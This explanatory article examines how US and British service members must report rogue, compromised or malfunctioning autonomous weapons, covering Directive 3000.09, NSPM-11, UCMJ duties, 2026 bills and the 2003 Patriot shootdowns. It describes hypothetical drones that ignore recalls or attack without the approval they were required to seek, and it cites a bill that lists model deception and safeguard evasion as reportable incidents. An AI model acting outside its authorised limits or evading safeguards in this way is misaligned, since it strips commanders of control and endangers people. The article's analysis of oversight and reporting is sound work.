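# Reporting a compromised or rogue autonomous system up the military chain of command, and why unclear command lines are dangerous in a nuclear crisis

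## The chain of command and the systems within it

A junior officer on watch orders an armed unmanned vessel to return, but it holds its course. Its radio may have failed, an intruder may have taken control, or its software may be working as built and still steering it away from the ship. The officer has to decide what to stop, whom to tell and how fast.

Armed forces handle such an event through the chain of command, the line of superiors and subordinates that links the head of government to the person at the console. Orders and the authority to act on them pass down this line, while the information superiors need to give sensible orders, such as positions, losses and faults, passes up it, and each flow depends on the other. A commander who has not heard that a vessel has stopped answering will keep giving orders as if it still obeyed them, and a watch officer without authority to disable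 the vessel must wait for a superior who has it.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets US policy on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as "the properly designated succession of individuals" through which authority, direction and control flow "to accomplish a lawful objective". On a plain reading, software cannot be a link in that succession, and an instruction from an intruder carries no authority however genuine it looks. The definition covers only what passes down the chain and omits reports sent up it. The memorandum's definition of "controllability" as the ability to monitor and correct a system comes closer to covering reports, since monitoring achieves little unless somebody passes on what it finds. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*,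 the memorandum places accountability for AI use inside the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators. This makes a report that stalls halfway up the chain more harmful.

### Two chains and one drone unit

The United States has two chains of command. Title 10 of the US Code, section 162, establishes the operational one. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on commanding military operations, it runs from the President to the Secretary of Defense (NSPM-11 uses the title Secretary of War) and then to the commanders of the combatant commands. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff transmits the Secretary's orders but commands no forces. A combatant command is a headquarters responsible for a region or a function; Central Command, for instance, covers most of the Middle East. These commands carry out joint operations with units that the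 services assign to them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the Defense Department explains. Below the combatant commander, the chain continues through subordinate headquarters to the unit.

The administrative chain runs from the Secretary of Defense through the civilian heads of the services, such as the Secretary of the Army, and manages people, equipment and support. USIP's *Guide for Participants in Peace, Stability, and Relief Operations*, an older handbook for civilians in the field, describes the operational and administrative lines as two branches of one national chain. These branches can be so separate that the Army's Chief of Staff, its most senior general, has no operational command over Army units once they deploy. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on control of the military includes the civilian service secretaries,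 along with the President and the Secretary of Defense, among the leaders who need a clear and unified chain to command and control forces.

If an Army drone company based in Texas were deployed to the Middle East, a task force commander under Central Command would have operational control, which is authority over its missions, including where the drones fly and what they may strike. The Army would keep administrative control, so it would train the operators, buy the aircraft and maintain the software. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text of Directive 3000.09, divides duties over autonomous weapons in much the same way. The services must design and test the weapons, certify that operators have been properly trained, and watch for changes in design or surroundings that require new tests. Combatant commanders must use the weapons in line with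 that design, testing and training.

One evening one of the company's drones fails to turn back. The task force commander wants to know where it is heading and whether the remaining drones can fly the night's mission. The Army office that manages the software wants every drone on the ground, with its records intact, because units in Europe and Korea run the same program. Both claims are legitimate, but they conflict. If the captain tells only the task force, the unit in Korea may keep flying with the same fault, and if the captain tells only the Army office, the task force may plan around an aircraft it no longer controls. Another headquarters may eventually have a claim too, because the Pentagon wants an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described the command in autumn 2026 as still a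 concept. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for it.

### What the system was allowed to do

Determining whether a weapon is acting outside its orders requires knowing how much its commanders left it to decide. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon must update under NSPM-11, classifies weapons on that basis. It counts a weapon system as autonomous if, after activation, the system can select targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Selecting a target means identifying a particular object or group of objects for engagement.

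Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems belong to that category. They too can select and engage targets on their own, but they are designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, including when the weapon has failed. Some defend ships and bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The directive lets such a weapon track and identify possible targets, draw an operator's attention to them, rank those already selected and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which ones to engage. Many homing missiles are semi-autonomous, including some that lock on only after launch. A "specific target group" must be discrete, such as a particular flotilla rather than enemy vessels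 in general.

Academic writers more often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* matches the first phrase roughly to semi-autonomous weapons and the second to operator-supervised ones. The article adds that a weapon's category depends on more than its engineering. The American defence company Anduril sells the Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. The military can therefore use policy and procedure to run a machine with the abilities of an autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one.

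The person watching the screen must know what a drone is authorised to do, as well as what it can do, to recognise an unauthorised attack. If a drone that is able to attack on its own but required to ask first picks out and attacks a truck without asking, it has exceeded its authority. The same attack would be routine if commanders had approved the drone for autonomous use against trucks in that area.

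Sometimes the authority itself is vague. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has broken up to seek cover. The directive's wording does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it. The responsibility of the commander who approved the original target is also unclear if the hunt ends in a violation of the law of war. An operator who saw the drones split up to chase individual tanks could not be sure whether they were exceeding their orders and should be reported.

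Much military AI, such as a program that summarises intelligence or a stand-alone tool that recommends targets to a planning staff, is not a weapon. Directive 3000.09 expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems, along with unarmed platforms and cyber capabilities. The boundary is hard to draw because the directive does cover a weapon that cues targets to its own operator. It is harder still to draw for AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks in several steps, which Just Security could not place clearly in any of the Pentagon's categories. The directive requires testing for weapons that incorporate AI, so NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* is too sweeping when it describes the directive as not covering the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it, but the description is fair for software outside the weapon.

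Problems in such software are also harder to see than a vessel's failure to respond to a recall. When a recommendation tool uses false data, its recommendation looks ordinary, a person approves it, and a weapon operates as ordered. People may discover the mistake only after the strike.

### Malfunction, compromise and rogue behaviour

A system malfunctions when a fault, such as a broken part, a coding error or a dropped radio link, stops it from doing what its designers built it to do. A compromised system may work perfectly, but an unauthorised person or state is controlling it, altering it or feeding it false data. A rogue system acts outside what its commanders authorised, even though no outsider is controlling it and nothing need be broken. Its programming or training may have led it to carry out the task in a way that nobody foresaw. Engineers could reasonably disagree about whether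 a given bug counts as a malfunction or rogue behaviour. The directive requires testers to look for both, with an "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" as well as ordinary checks of hardware and software.

For most purposes US policy does not separate the three. The directive uses "failure" for any "actual or perceived" loss of intended function, and the causes it lists include human error, coding mistakes, jamming, enemy cyber-attacks, tampering in the supply chain and surprises on the battlefield. NSPM-11 likewise groups technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks under "AI incident response". Because the directive counts a perceived failure as a failure, a watch officer can report one before anyone has worked out the cause.

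The commander who receives the report needs to know the cause, because different causes threaten different things. A broken antenna endangers one vessel and whatever lies in its path. Badly designed or trained software endangers every vessel that runs it. An intruder endangers anything else they can reach, and raises the question of which state, if any, sent them.

These causes can all look the same at the console. The officer in the opening case sees a track on a screen that does not turn toward home. A dead receiver would produce that track, and so would jamming, a hostile takeover of the controls, false position data, or software that treats the mission as still in force. Telling them apart requires signal records, software logs and the experience of other ships with the same equipment. A junior officer seldom has these to hand, and specialists need time to read them. The directive requires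 that a weapon's controls give operators "transparent feedback on system status", which should help when a part has failed, but less so when the system supplying the feedback is itself in doubt.

The two chains also make an innocent explanation possible. Another headquarters with a valid claim on the vessel may have changed its tasking or software without telling the watch. The officer can't rule that out from the screen and has to ask up the line, where somebody has to know whether such a change was made.

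### AI that acts first

Unlike the cases above, in which a machine fails to follow a person's orders, the Pentagon's planning now anticipates AI that acts without waiting for an order. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision of its joint targeting doctrine, which sets out how US forces decide what to fire at. The document is unclassified but not public, and outsiders know of it mainly from a June 2026 Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes present practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. Elsewhere the doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of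 operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not strictly contradict the chapter, which is about the future, while the official was describing the present. But the assurance is weaker than it sounds, because it depends largely on which decisions count as "critical", and Directive 3000.09 already allows defensive weapons to select and engage incoming threats while an operator supervises.

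The change would make trouble harder to notice. When a person starts every action, any action that nobody started shows that something is wrong. If AI routinely starts actions and a person monitors them, the monitor has to recognise when one falls outside what commanders authorised. This takes more knowledge and, according to the doctrine, the monitor will have less time to apply it because AI will shorten the interval between detecting a target and firing on it.

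### Where nuclear weapons are involved

With conventional weapons, a late or mistaken report can lead to deaths, but commanders usually have some chance to correct the error by grounding the other drones, apologising, paying compensation, or holding their fire the next day. A nuclear exchange would leave little or no chance to do this, and a government that believes it is under attack may have only minutes to judge who struck and who gave the order.

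Suppose the unmanned vessel is heading for another nuclear power's submarine base. Officers there see an armed American vessel approaching part of their deterrent, but they cannot see that somebody has ordered it home. Only the US government can tell them so with any authority, and only if the watch officer's report has reached the people around the President. The President alone can order American nuclear use, and would have to weigh whatever the other side did next. If the report is stuck between two headquarters because each thought the vessel was the other's responsibility, the US government has nothing accurate to tell the other government, which will decide based on what its own sensors show.

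## Where the duty to report comes from

No published US rule specifically orders service members to report a rogue autonomous system. A watch officer whose unmanned vessel ignores a recall still very likely has a duty to report it under older, more general rules on neglect of duty, possible war crimes, accidents and network intrusions. These rules apply to different events and require reports to different recipients. Several apply at once when a machine has hurt somebody or an outsider has broken into it. Coverage is weakest when a machine has exceeded its orders without hurting anyone and without an intruder's help. The duty then depends mostly on what the officer's commander has told the watch to report and what any competent officer would know to report.

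No wider civilian scheme fills the gap either. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley told defence contractors that no federal programme comprehensively monitors AI incidents.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires of users

Most of the duties in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, fall on the people who design, test, buy and approve the weapons. Many autonomous weapons, for instance, need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

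The people who authorise, direct or operate a weapon have a much shorter list of duties. They must use it "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, the rules of engagement and the weapon's safety rules. Combatant commanders must also keep each weapon within its approved uses, and must obtain a senior review before modifying or employing it in a way that goes beyond them. Neither list includes a duty to report a weapon that does not behave as intended.

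This is an odd omission, because other parts of the directive depend on reports from the field. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, the reviewers must verify that monitoring will detect changes in its surroundings, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. They must also verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered later. Neither safeguard works unless somebody who sees the behaviour reports it. The Pentagon's director of operational testing sets standards for collecting data after fielding, but they apply to the offices that run weapons programmes.

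Under the directive, a weapon must break off an engagement or get the operator's input before continuing if it cannot finish within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. This is the only warning the directive builds into an engagement, and it goes from the weapon to the operator. The directive has no similar rule for what the operator must do if the weapon does neither.

The directive's reference to safety rules may create a duty to report. The directive defines these rules as guidance from a competent authority on problems that carry a significant risk of a mishap. If the rules for a particular drone told crews to report any flight outside the assigned area, an operator who saw such a flight and didn't report it would breach both those rules and the directive's standard of care. But each weapon's rules would have to include such a requirement, and few of these rules are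 public.

A new version of the directive could close the gap. NSPM-11 gave the Secretary of War 90 days from 5 June 2026, until 3 September, to issue an update. A week after the memorandum came out, Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), treated the update as still to come and thought it could radically change the American approach. No reissue has appeared in news coverage since the deadline, although the Pentagon could have signed one without releasing it, so the January 2023 text is the latest public version. The memorandum calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and requires a yearly review of the directive, but it does not mention reports from operators, which leaves open what a new version would contain about them.

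### Orders and neglect

The penalties for failing to report come from the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law that Congress wrote for the armed forces. It applies to service members everywhere. During a declared war or a contingency operation, it also applies to civilians who serve with or accompany a force in the field. These civilians can include a contractor's drone technicians.

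Article 92 of the Code creates three offences, and they differ in what the accused must have known:

- Violating a lawful general order or regulation, meaning one that a senior authority such as a service secretary or a general in command has issued to the force at large. Ignorance of the order is no defence.
- Disobeying any other lawful order that the accused had a duty to obey. The prosecution must prove that the accused actually knew of it.
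- Dereliction of duty. The prosecution must prove that the accused had a duty, "knew or reasonably should have known" of it, and failed to perform it wilfully, through neglect or through culpable inefficiency.

Dereliction matters most here because the duty need not appear in any order about autonomous systems. Under the Manual for Courts-Martial, the President's rules for applying the Code, a duty can come from a treaty, statute, regulation, lawful order, standard operating procedure or the custom of the service. A prosecutor could argue that every navy expects a watch officer to tell the captain when an armed vessel in the officer's charge stops obeying orders, and a defence expert would be unlikely to dispute this.

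The words "reasonably should have known" apply to the duty to report, not to the event. A court would ask separately whether the officer should have noticed that something was wrong, judging by the care a reasonably prudent person would take in the same position. An officer who knows that faults must be reported to the captain might still have had no reason to suspect one if the display showed the vessel turning for home. Training records would matter to both questions. The training certificate that Directive 3000.09 requires may protect a service from criticism, but it would also make it harder for the operator to plead ignorance. The Manual excuses honest ineptitude, so a sailor who tried hard but could not understand an unfamiliar display would not be derelict.

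The Navy has already punished an officer for dereliction of duty after she failed to pass a warning upward. The destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan in June 2017, killing seven sailors. The Navy's inquiry found that the officer of the deck had not called the captain about nearby ships, as his standing orders required. She pleaded guilty to dereliction in 2018 and received a letter of reprimand and the loss of half her pay for three months. The case did not involve a rogue autonomous system, but the officer had watched a danger develop without telling the captain, who had the authority and experience to deal with it.

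The case also suggests that the simplest way to create a clear duty is through a captain's standing orders, which routinely list the events for which the watch must wake the captain. Adding "any unmanned vessel that fails to answer a recall" to that list turns a debatable custom into an order, and a watch officer who has read and signed it can no longer dispute the duty. The order can also name who must receive the report, which Article 92 does not do.

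Some service-wide instructions are broad enough to cover a rogue machine without naming one. The Army's third general order for guards tells the soldier to report emergencies and "anything not covered in my instructions" to the commander of the relief, who is in charge of that shift of guards. A Navy sentry must call the officer of the deck in any case the instructions do not cover. These orders apply to people on guard, so they would cover a sentry who saw a patrol robot leave its route, but not an analyst who noticed the same thing on a map in another building.

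Article 1137 of the Navy Regulations requires everyone in the naval service to report to superior authority, as soon as possible, any offences against the Code that they observe. A machine cannot commit such an offence, so the article applies only if a person has committed one, for example by loading unapproved software onto the vessel.

Pentagon directives seldom support the heavier charge of violating a general regulation. Under the Manual, regulations that only give guidelines for running military functions may not be enforceable through that charge, and much of Directive 3000.09 assigns tasks to officials and offices. Prosecutors would usually have to use such a document as evidence of a duty and charge dereliction, which has a much lower maximum penalty in the Manual's 2024 edition.

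| Offence | Longest confinement | Other maximum penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Violating a general order or regulation (Article 92) | 2 years | Dishonourable discharge, loss of all pay |
| Disobeying another lawful order (Article 92) | 6 months | Bad-conduct discharge, loss of all pay |
| Dereliction through neglect (Article 92) | 3 months | Loss of two-thirds of pay for 3 months |
| The same, causing death or grievous injury | 18 months | Bad-conduct discharge, loss of all pay |
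| Wilful dereliction (Article 92) | 6 months | Bad-conduct discharge, loss of all pay |
| The same, causing death or grievous injury | 2 years | Dishonourable discharge, loss of all pay |
| False official statement (Article 107) | 5 years | Dishonourable discharge, loss of all pay |
| Failing to suppress or report a mutiny (Article 94) | Life | Death |

### False reports and mutiny

Article 107 punishes a service member who makes an official statement, or signs an official record, knowing it to be false and intending to deceive, such as an officer who logs "all systems normal" to hide a lost hour. It does not require anyone to speak, so an officer who writes nothing about the vessel has not broken it. The maximum penalty for the lie is twenty times that for simple neglect, which gives an officer who has reported late a strong reason not to falsify the times afterwards.

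This article does not punish honest mistakes. An officer who sincerely reports a hostile takeover has not lied if the cause turns out to be a broken antenna. This should reassure people who hesitate to report because they do not yet know the cause, although fear of looking foolish probably keeps more of them quiet than fear of a court-martial does.

Article 94, on mutiny and sedition, contains the Code's most explicit duty to report. Anyone subject to the Code who knows, or has reason to believe, that a mutiny is taking place must take all reasonable means to inform a superior commissioned officer or the commanding officer. Failing to do so can be punished by death. A "rogue" weapon somewhat resembles a mutineer because it doesn't follow its commander's orders.

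The comparison fails under the article's own definition of mutiny. A mutineer must be a person subject to the Code and must intend to usurp or override lawful military authority. A program is not such a person, and no court has treated a software objective as criminal intent. Both requirements still apply when a lone mutineer commits the offence by creating violence or a disturbance, the part a rogue weapon might seem to match. A foreign intruder who steers the vessel is a person and may well intend to override American authority, but is not normally subject to the Code.

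The duty to report a mutiny would apply if crew members had taken over the vessel's controls to defy their captain. The watch officer would then have to report the crew members, who were using the machine. From the console, this might look the same as a software fault. The officer would have reason to believe a mutiny was under way after hearing the crew talk of seizing the controls, but not after only seeing the vessel's track fail to turn.

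### War crimes, accidents and intrusions

Three other sets of rules apply once the officer knows or suspects something about what the machine has done or why. The Pentagon enforces all three against service members mainly through Article 92, so the maximum penalties are the same.

DoD Directive 2311.01, which sets out the law-of-war programme, requires service members, civilian employees and contractors who accompany the force to report every "reportable incident" through the chain of command. Directive 3000.09 cites the edition of 2 July 2020. An incident is reportable if a unit commander or other responsible official determines, on credible information, that it potentially involves a war crime, another violation of the law of war, or conduct that would be a war crime if it took place in an armed conflict. The duty therefore applies even without a declared enemy. Because the commander makes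 the determination, a sergeant will often have to pass on the facts before anyone has decided whether they qualify.

Suppose the drone that was supposed to ask before attacking had, without asking, struck a truck carrying a family. The people who sent the drone may have failed to take the precautions that the law requires, for instance by flying it over a busy road after earlier warnings about its behaviour. The machine could not have committed a war crime, and an unintended attack is not automatically a violation, but the word "potentially" means that a possible violation by those people is enough for this directive to apply. If the drone had instead struck a truck full of enemy ammunition or fired into an empty hillside, it would have exceeded its authority just as clearly, but the directive would probably not apply.

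The main text on accidents is DoD Instruction 6055.07, issued in 2011 and since amended. It defines a mishap as an unplanned event that damages Defense Department property or injures its personnel, or that harms other people or their property through the department's activities. The unit notifies its commander and safety staff, and the report then goes to the service's safety centre. If the unmanned vessel ran aground or struck a fishing boat, the Navy would investigate it this way. Safety investigators look for causes so that the service can prevent a repeat, and they may promise witnesses confidentiality, which gives an embarrassed operator some reason to be frank. The services also collect reports of near misses, but the rules on who must submit one vary more than the rules for mishaps.

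The instruction excludes losses from direct enemy action. This makes sense for a drone shot down by a missile, but it is hard to apply to a vessel that hits a pier for unknown reasons. Whether the collision counts as an accident or as enemy action depends on whether somebody broke into the vessel's controls, and the unit may not learn that for weeks.

Cyber intrusions have their own reporting line. DoD Instruction 8530.03, of August 2023, assigns responsibilities for responding to cyber incidents, and a 2012 Joint Staff manual, CJCSM 6510.01B, sets out how to classify and handle them. The department's cybersecurity rules also cover computers built into weapons. Users report suspicious activity to their local cybersecurity staff, who pass it up towards US Cyber Command. The manual has an "investigating" category for suspicious events that still need review, so the watch can report a suspected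 takeover straight away.

If analysts review a rogue system's behavior and find no malicious activity, the manual has them file the event as an "explained anomaly", a category that includes system malfunctions and false alarms. This makes sense for people who defend networks, because nobody attacked the network. But it could be dangerous for the commander of the next vessel running the same software, who may take the absence of an intruder to mean that nothing is wrong with the system.

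A single incident at sea could therefore require three reports to three recipients. The law-of-war report goes up the chain of command, the mishap report goes to the service's safety centre, and the cyber report goes towards Cyber Command. None of the three rules requires its recipient to combine the reports. If the vessel holds its course for an hour, harms nothing, shows no sign of intrusion and then turns for home, the officer may have no duty to report under any of them. Any duty would then rest on the captain's standing orders, the custom of the service and the charge of dereliction.

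### A definition that misses the rogue system

NSPM-11 might fill only part of this gap. Its definition of "AI incident response" covers malfunctions as well as attacks, from preparation and detection to recovery, but only when they involve "performance degradation or data loss or spillage of AI systems".

The memorandum's definition of an incident easily covers a compromised or broken system, but it poorly fits one that works well and exceeds its authority. A drone that was told to watch a convoy but attacked it quickly and accurately has lost no data and has not performed worse in any ordinary sense. One could argue that performance includes staying within orders, and the memorandum gives this reading some support because it requires AI to be "steerable" and "controllable" and defines reliability as performing "as required". But it defines those qualities separately and does not mention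 them in its definition of an incident. Directive 3000.09 has a better definition of failure, which includes a system's inability to perform "as intended or designed". Under that definition, a weapon that attacks without requesting approval has failed if its commanders intended it to request approval first, even if every component worked.

The narrow definition of "AI incident response" may matter less than it seems, because no operative paragraph of the published memorandum uses the phrase. For now, the definition has no effect. The drafters may have meant it for the classified annex or for later policies. The White House also gave the Committee on National Security Systems and the Office of Management and Budget the same 90-day deadline to produce a governance policy for AI in national security systems, with "reporting requirements". If that policy uses this definition, agencies could record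 hacked and broken systems but omit ones that disobey instructions. Either way, the requirements might fall on agencies and not on individual operators.

### The 2026 proposals in Congress

Several proposals in Congress use wording that would catch a rogue system, though none clearly orders the watch officer to report one.

The broadest proposal came from the House Armed Services subcommittee responsible for cyber and information technology, which published a draft for the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 27 May 2026. According to Wiley's alert, a "covered AI incident" would include any event in which an AI system causes, or could foreseeably cause, unintended harm or makes performance materially worse. It would also include a system that "operates outside approved guardrails", which is close to the definition of a rogue system and requires neither damage nor an intruder. The draft also covers "AI vulnerabilities",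 which include weaknesses that could lead to unauthorised behaviour, so it would apply to engineers who find flaws as well as officers who see their effects. An official designated by the Secretary of Defense would run the programme and track, analyse and correct the reported problems.

The draft is much less clear about who would have to report. It would protect disclosures by service members, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors, and it emphasises good faith and reporting without punishment. Wiley's lawyers could not tell from it which of these people, if any, would be obliged to report. They also found the definitions "incredibly broad" and warned that companies might become more hesitant to share unfinished models with the government. That worry is reasonable for a contractor, but broad definitions help a captain with an unresponsive vessel, who would otherwise have to diagnose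 the problem before reporting it.

The Senate Armed Services Committee instead proposed a repository for AI failures and near misses. The present rules are weakest on near misses, and a shared record could show the Army that a fault in Texas had already appeared in Korea. The repository's value would depend on whether units had to contribute and how soon.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a separate bill, S. 4656, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It has the most detailed list of triggers for reporting. Its "covered incidents" include theft of a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), tampering with training data, supply chain compromises, and attempts by foreign adversaries to gain access. They also include "materially concerning model behavior" that the Pentagon had not already been told about, such as deception,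 evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action".

The reporting duty in section 5 applies to companies, not troops. The Secretary of Defense would have to add a clause to contracts with firms that supply "frontier" AI models, meaning large general-purpose models that the Secretary has designated as significant for national security. The clause would require these firms to report an incident to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering within days of discovering it. A firm that broke the clause would presumably face contractual remedies, and the section sets no criminal penalty of its own. The maker of the unmanned vessel's navigation software would not have to report unless it also supplied a designated model. The section also exempts behaviour already disclosed, so a firm that had once warned the Pentagon about a fault might not have to report an incident in which that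 fault sent a vessel off course.

Under the bill, the Secretary would pass each report to a list of offices, including the contracting officer, the Pentagon's chief AI and information officers, the National Security Agency's AI security centre and Cyber Command. The list does not include the combatant commander whose forces are using the model, though the Secretary could add one. As drafted, the bill could leave a task force unaware of a dangerous fault just before a mission, even though the contracting officer had been told.

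Section 4 would require the Secretary to ensure that an identified person or chain of people was accountable for decisions in each high-consequence use of AI, including autonomous weapons. Those people would need the practical ability to pause or shut down the system, and "procedures for elevating uncertainty, anomalous outputs, or significant incidents" for further human review. The Pentagon would therefore have to create a route for the watch officer's report. Section 4 would not itself require the officer to use that route, but Article 92 would once the procedure existed.

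The bill would also require the Secretary to notify the armed services committees of Congress within seven days of receiving a contractor's initial report, or of the department's own discovery of a covered incident. That deadline would give the Secretary good reason to order units to report promptly.

None of this had become law by 17 November 2026, because Congress had not passed a final fiscal 2027 NDAA. The House had approved its bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. Members amended the bill on the floor, so what the House passed may differ from the subcommittee's draft. The U.S. Senate's *S. 4784* (2026), the committee's version, went onto the calendar on 15 June and then stalled. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) attributes the delay to Democratic objections over the level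 of defence spending and the conflict with Iran.

Committee staff began to reconcile the two bills in September without waiting for a Senate vote. The leaders of the two armed services committees planned to meet for the first time in the week after 17 November, and a floor vote was unlikely before December. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Senate committee, expected the NDAA and the defence spending bill to "get resolved at the same time". This ties the AI provisions to an unrelated budget dispute. The law firm Holland & Knight, in its commentary for Legal 500, still considered enactment likely, though probably only after significant cuts or changes to partisan House provisions. Any bill, including S. 4656, that has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again in a Congress with Democratic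 majorities in both chambers.

### International law and the British rules

The best-known international duty to report is in Article 87 of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions' protection for victims of war. States that have joined it must require their military commanders to prevent breaches of the Conventions and the Protocol, suppress them where necessary, and report them to "competent authorities". The United States signed the Protocol in 1977 but has never ratified it, so Article 87 does not bind the country as treaty law. The United Kingdom ratified it in 1998.

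Article 87 applies to commanders, whereas the American Directive 2311.01 extends the duty to everyone in the force and to contractors who accompany it. Both depend on a possible breach of the law, so neither requires a report when a weapon disobeys its commanders but endangers no one the law protects. The Protocol also refers to members of the armed forces and "other persons" under a commander's control, which does not include drones. It would apply to a drone indirectly, through the commander's responsibility for the people who use it. If a commander learns that a weapon keeps hitting civilian vehicles and subordinates continue to launch it, the commander knows that they may be about to commit a breach. Article 87 then requires steps to prevent it, and each country's own law determines the penalty for failing to take them.

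The British Ministry of Defence published the first part of JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, so it can cover a targeting tool or planning program that falls outside US Directive 3000.09. It deals mainly with how systems are governed from design to use, and it requires the major defence organisations to appoint a senior officer accountable for the responsible use of AI. A British unit therefore has an identifiable office with an interest in hearing about a misbehaving system, whereas an American captain would have to look for one.

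In Britain, as in the United States, the penalty for a service member who fails to report comes from general military law. Under section 15 of the Armed Forces Act 2006, a person who fails to perform a duty without reasonable excuse, or performs it negligently, can be imprisoned for up to two years. Section 13 sets the same maximum for breaking a standing order if the accused knew, or "could reasonably be expected to know", of it. A British captain who wanted to make sure the crew had a duty to report rogue vessels would therefore write it into the ship's standing orders, as an American captain would.

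## Recognising the threat and stopping the system

A duty to report a rogue vessel has no effect until someone on watch notices a problem. Malfunction, compromise and rogue behaviour can look alike at the console, but some warning signs point slightly more to one than to the others.

### What the operator can see

The leanings in this table are rough judgements, not measured frequencies.

| Sign | Cause it favours | How strongly |
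|---|---|---|
| The system ignores a command | Malfunction, usually a lost radio link | Weakly. Jamming and a hostile takeover produce the same silence. |
| It leaves its assigned area or runs past its time limit | Malfunction or rogue behaviour, about equally | Very weakly. False position data would have the same effect. |
| It picks a target that nobody selected | Rogue behaviour | Moderately, if commanders had not approved it to choose targets. A bad sensor or false data could also explain it. |
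| Its status data disagree with an independent sensor | Malfunction in peacetime, compromise when an enemy is active nearby | Weakly. The independent sensor may be the one at fault. |
| Its software or tasking changes without explanation | Compromise | Moderately, but only once every headquarters with a claim on the system denies making the change. |

A second observation often helps more than the first. If the unmanned vessel acknowledges the recall but holds its course, a dead receiver can't be the cause. If the vessel reports a position inside its area while the ship's radar shows it two miles outside, a navigation fault or false position data becomes more likely. If it also reports being outside, its navigation is probably sound, and the more likely cause is the software or whoever is giving it instructions.

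Newer software may give less warning of a failure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants Congress to set limits on autonomous weapons, argued in April 2026 that older systems follow written rules that engineers can trace after an accident, while programs that learn from data can fail without the signs operators know how to spot. A targeting program trained on one region may give wrong answers in another while reporting high confidence. The distinction is fair, but tracing a mistake afterwards does little to help a crew that has a minute to decide.

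### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US crews operating Patriot, a ground-based air and missile defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Both times the system classified the aircraft as a missile, and the crew believed the classification was correct.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the first shootdown. Late on 22 March, a Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot battery's radar showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, coming directly towards the battery. The battery's crew sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement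 allowed, and killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

The computer had applied its criteria correctly, but they were far too broad. They covered the many kinds of anti-radiation missile available worldwide, and the inquiry thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's descent happened to fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, and nothing in the cockpit warned the crew. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification signal that every coalition aircraft used.

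The crew also had little else to check the symbol against. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture. The inquiry judged that a fuller picture would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft. It also found that if they had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But they had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

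US Central Command's investigation put more weight on the Tornado's failed equipment. It concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but counted those rules among the causes of the shootdown.

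On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken it for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to a Washington Post report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Having three groups of people involved adds little protection if they all rely on the same classification.

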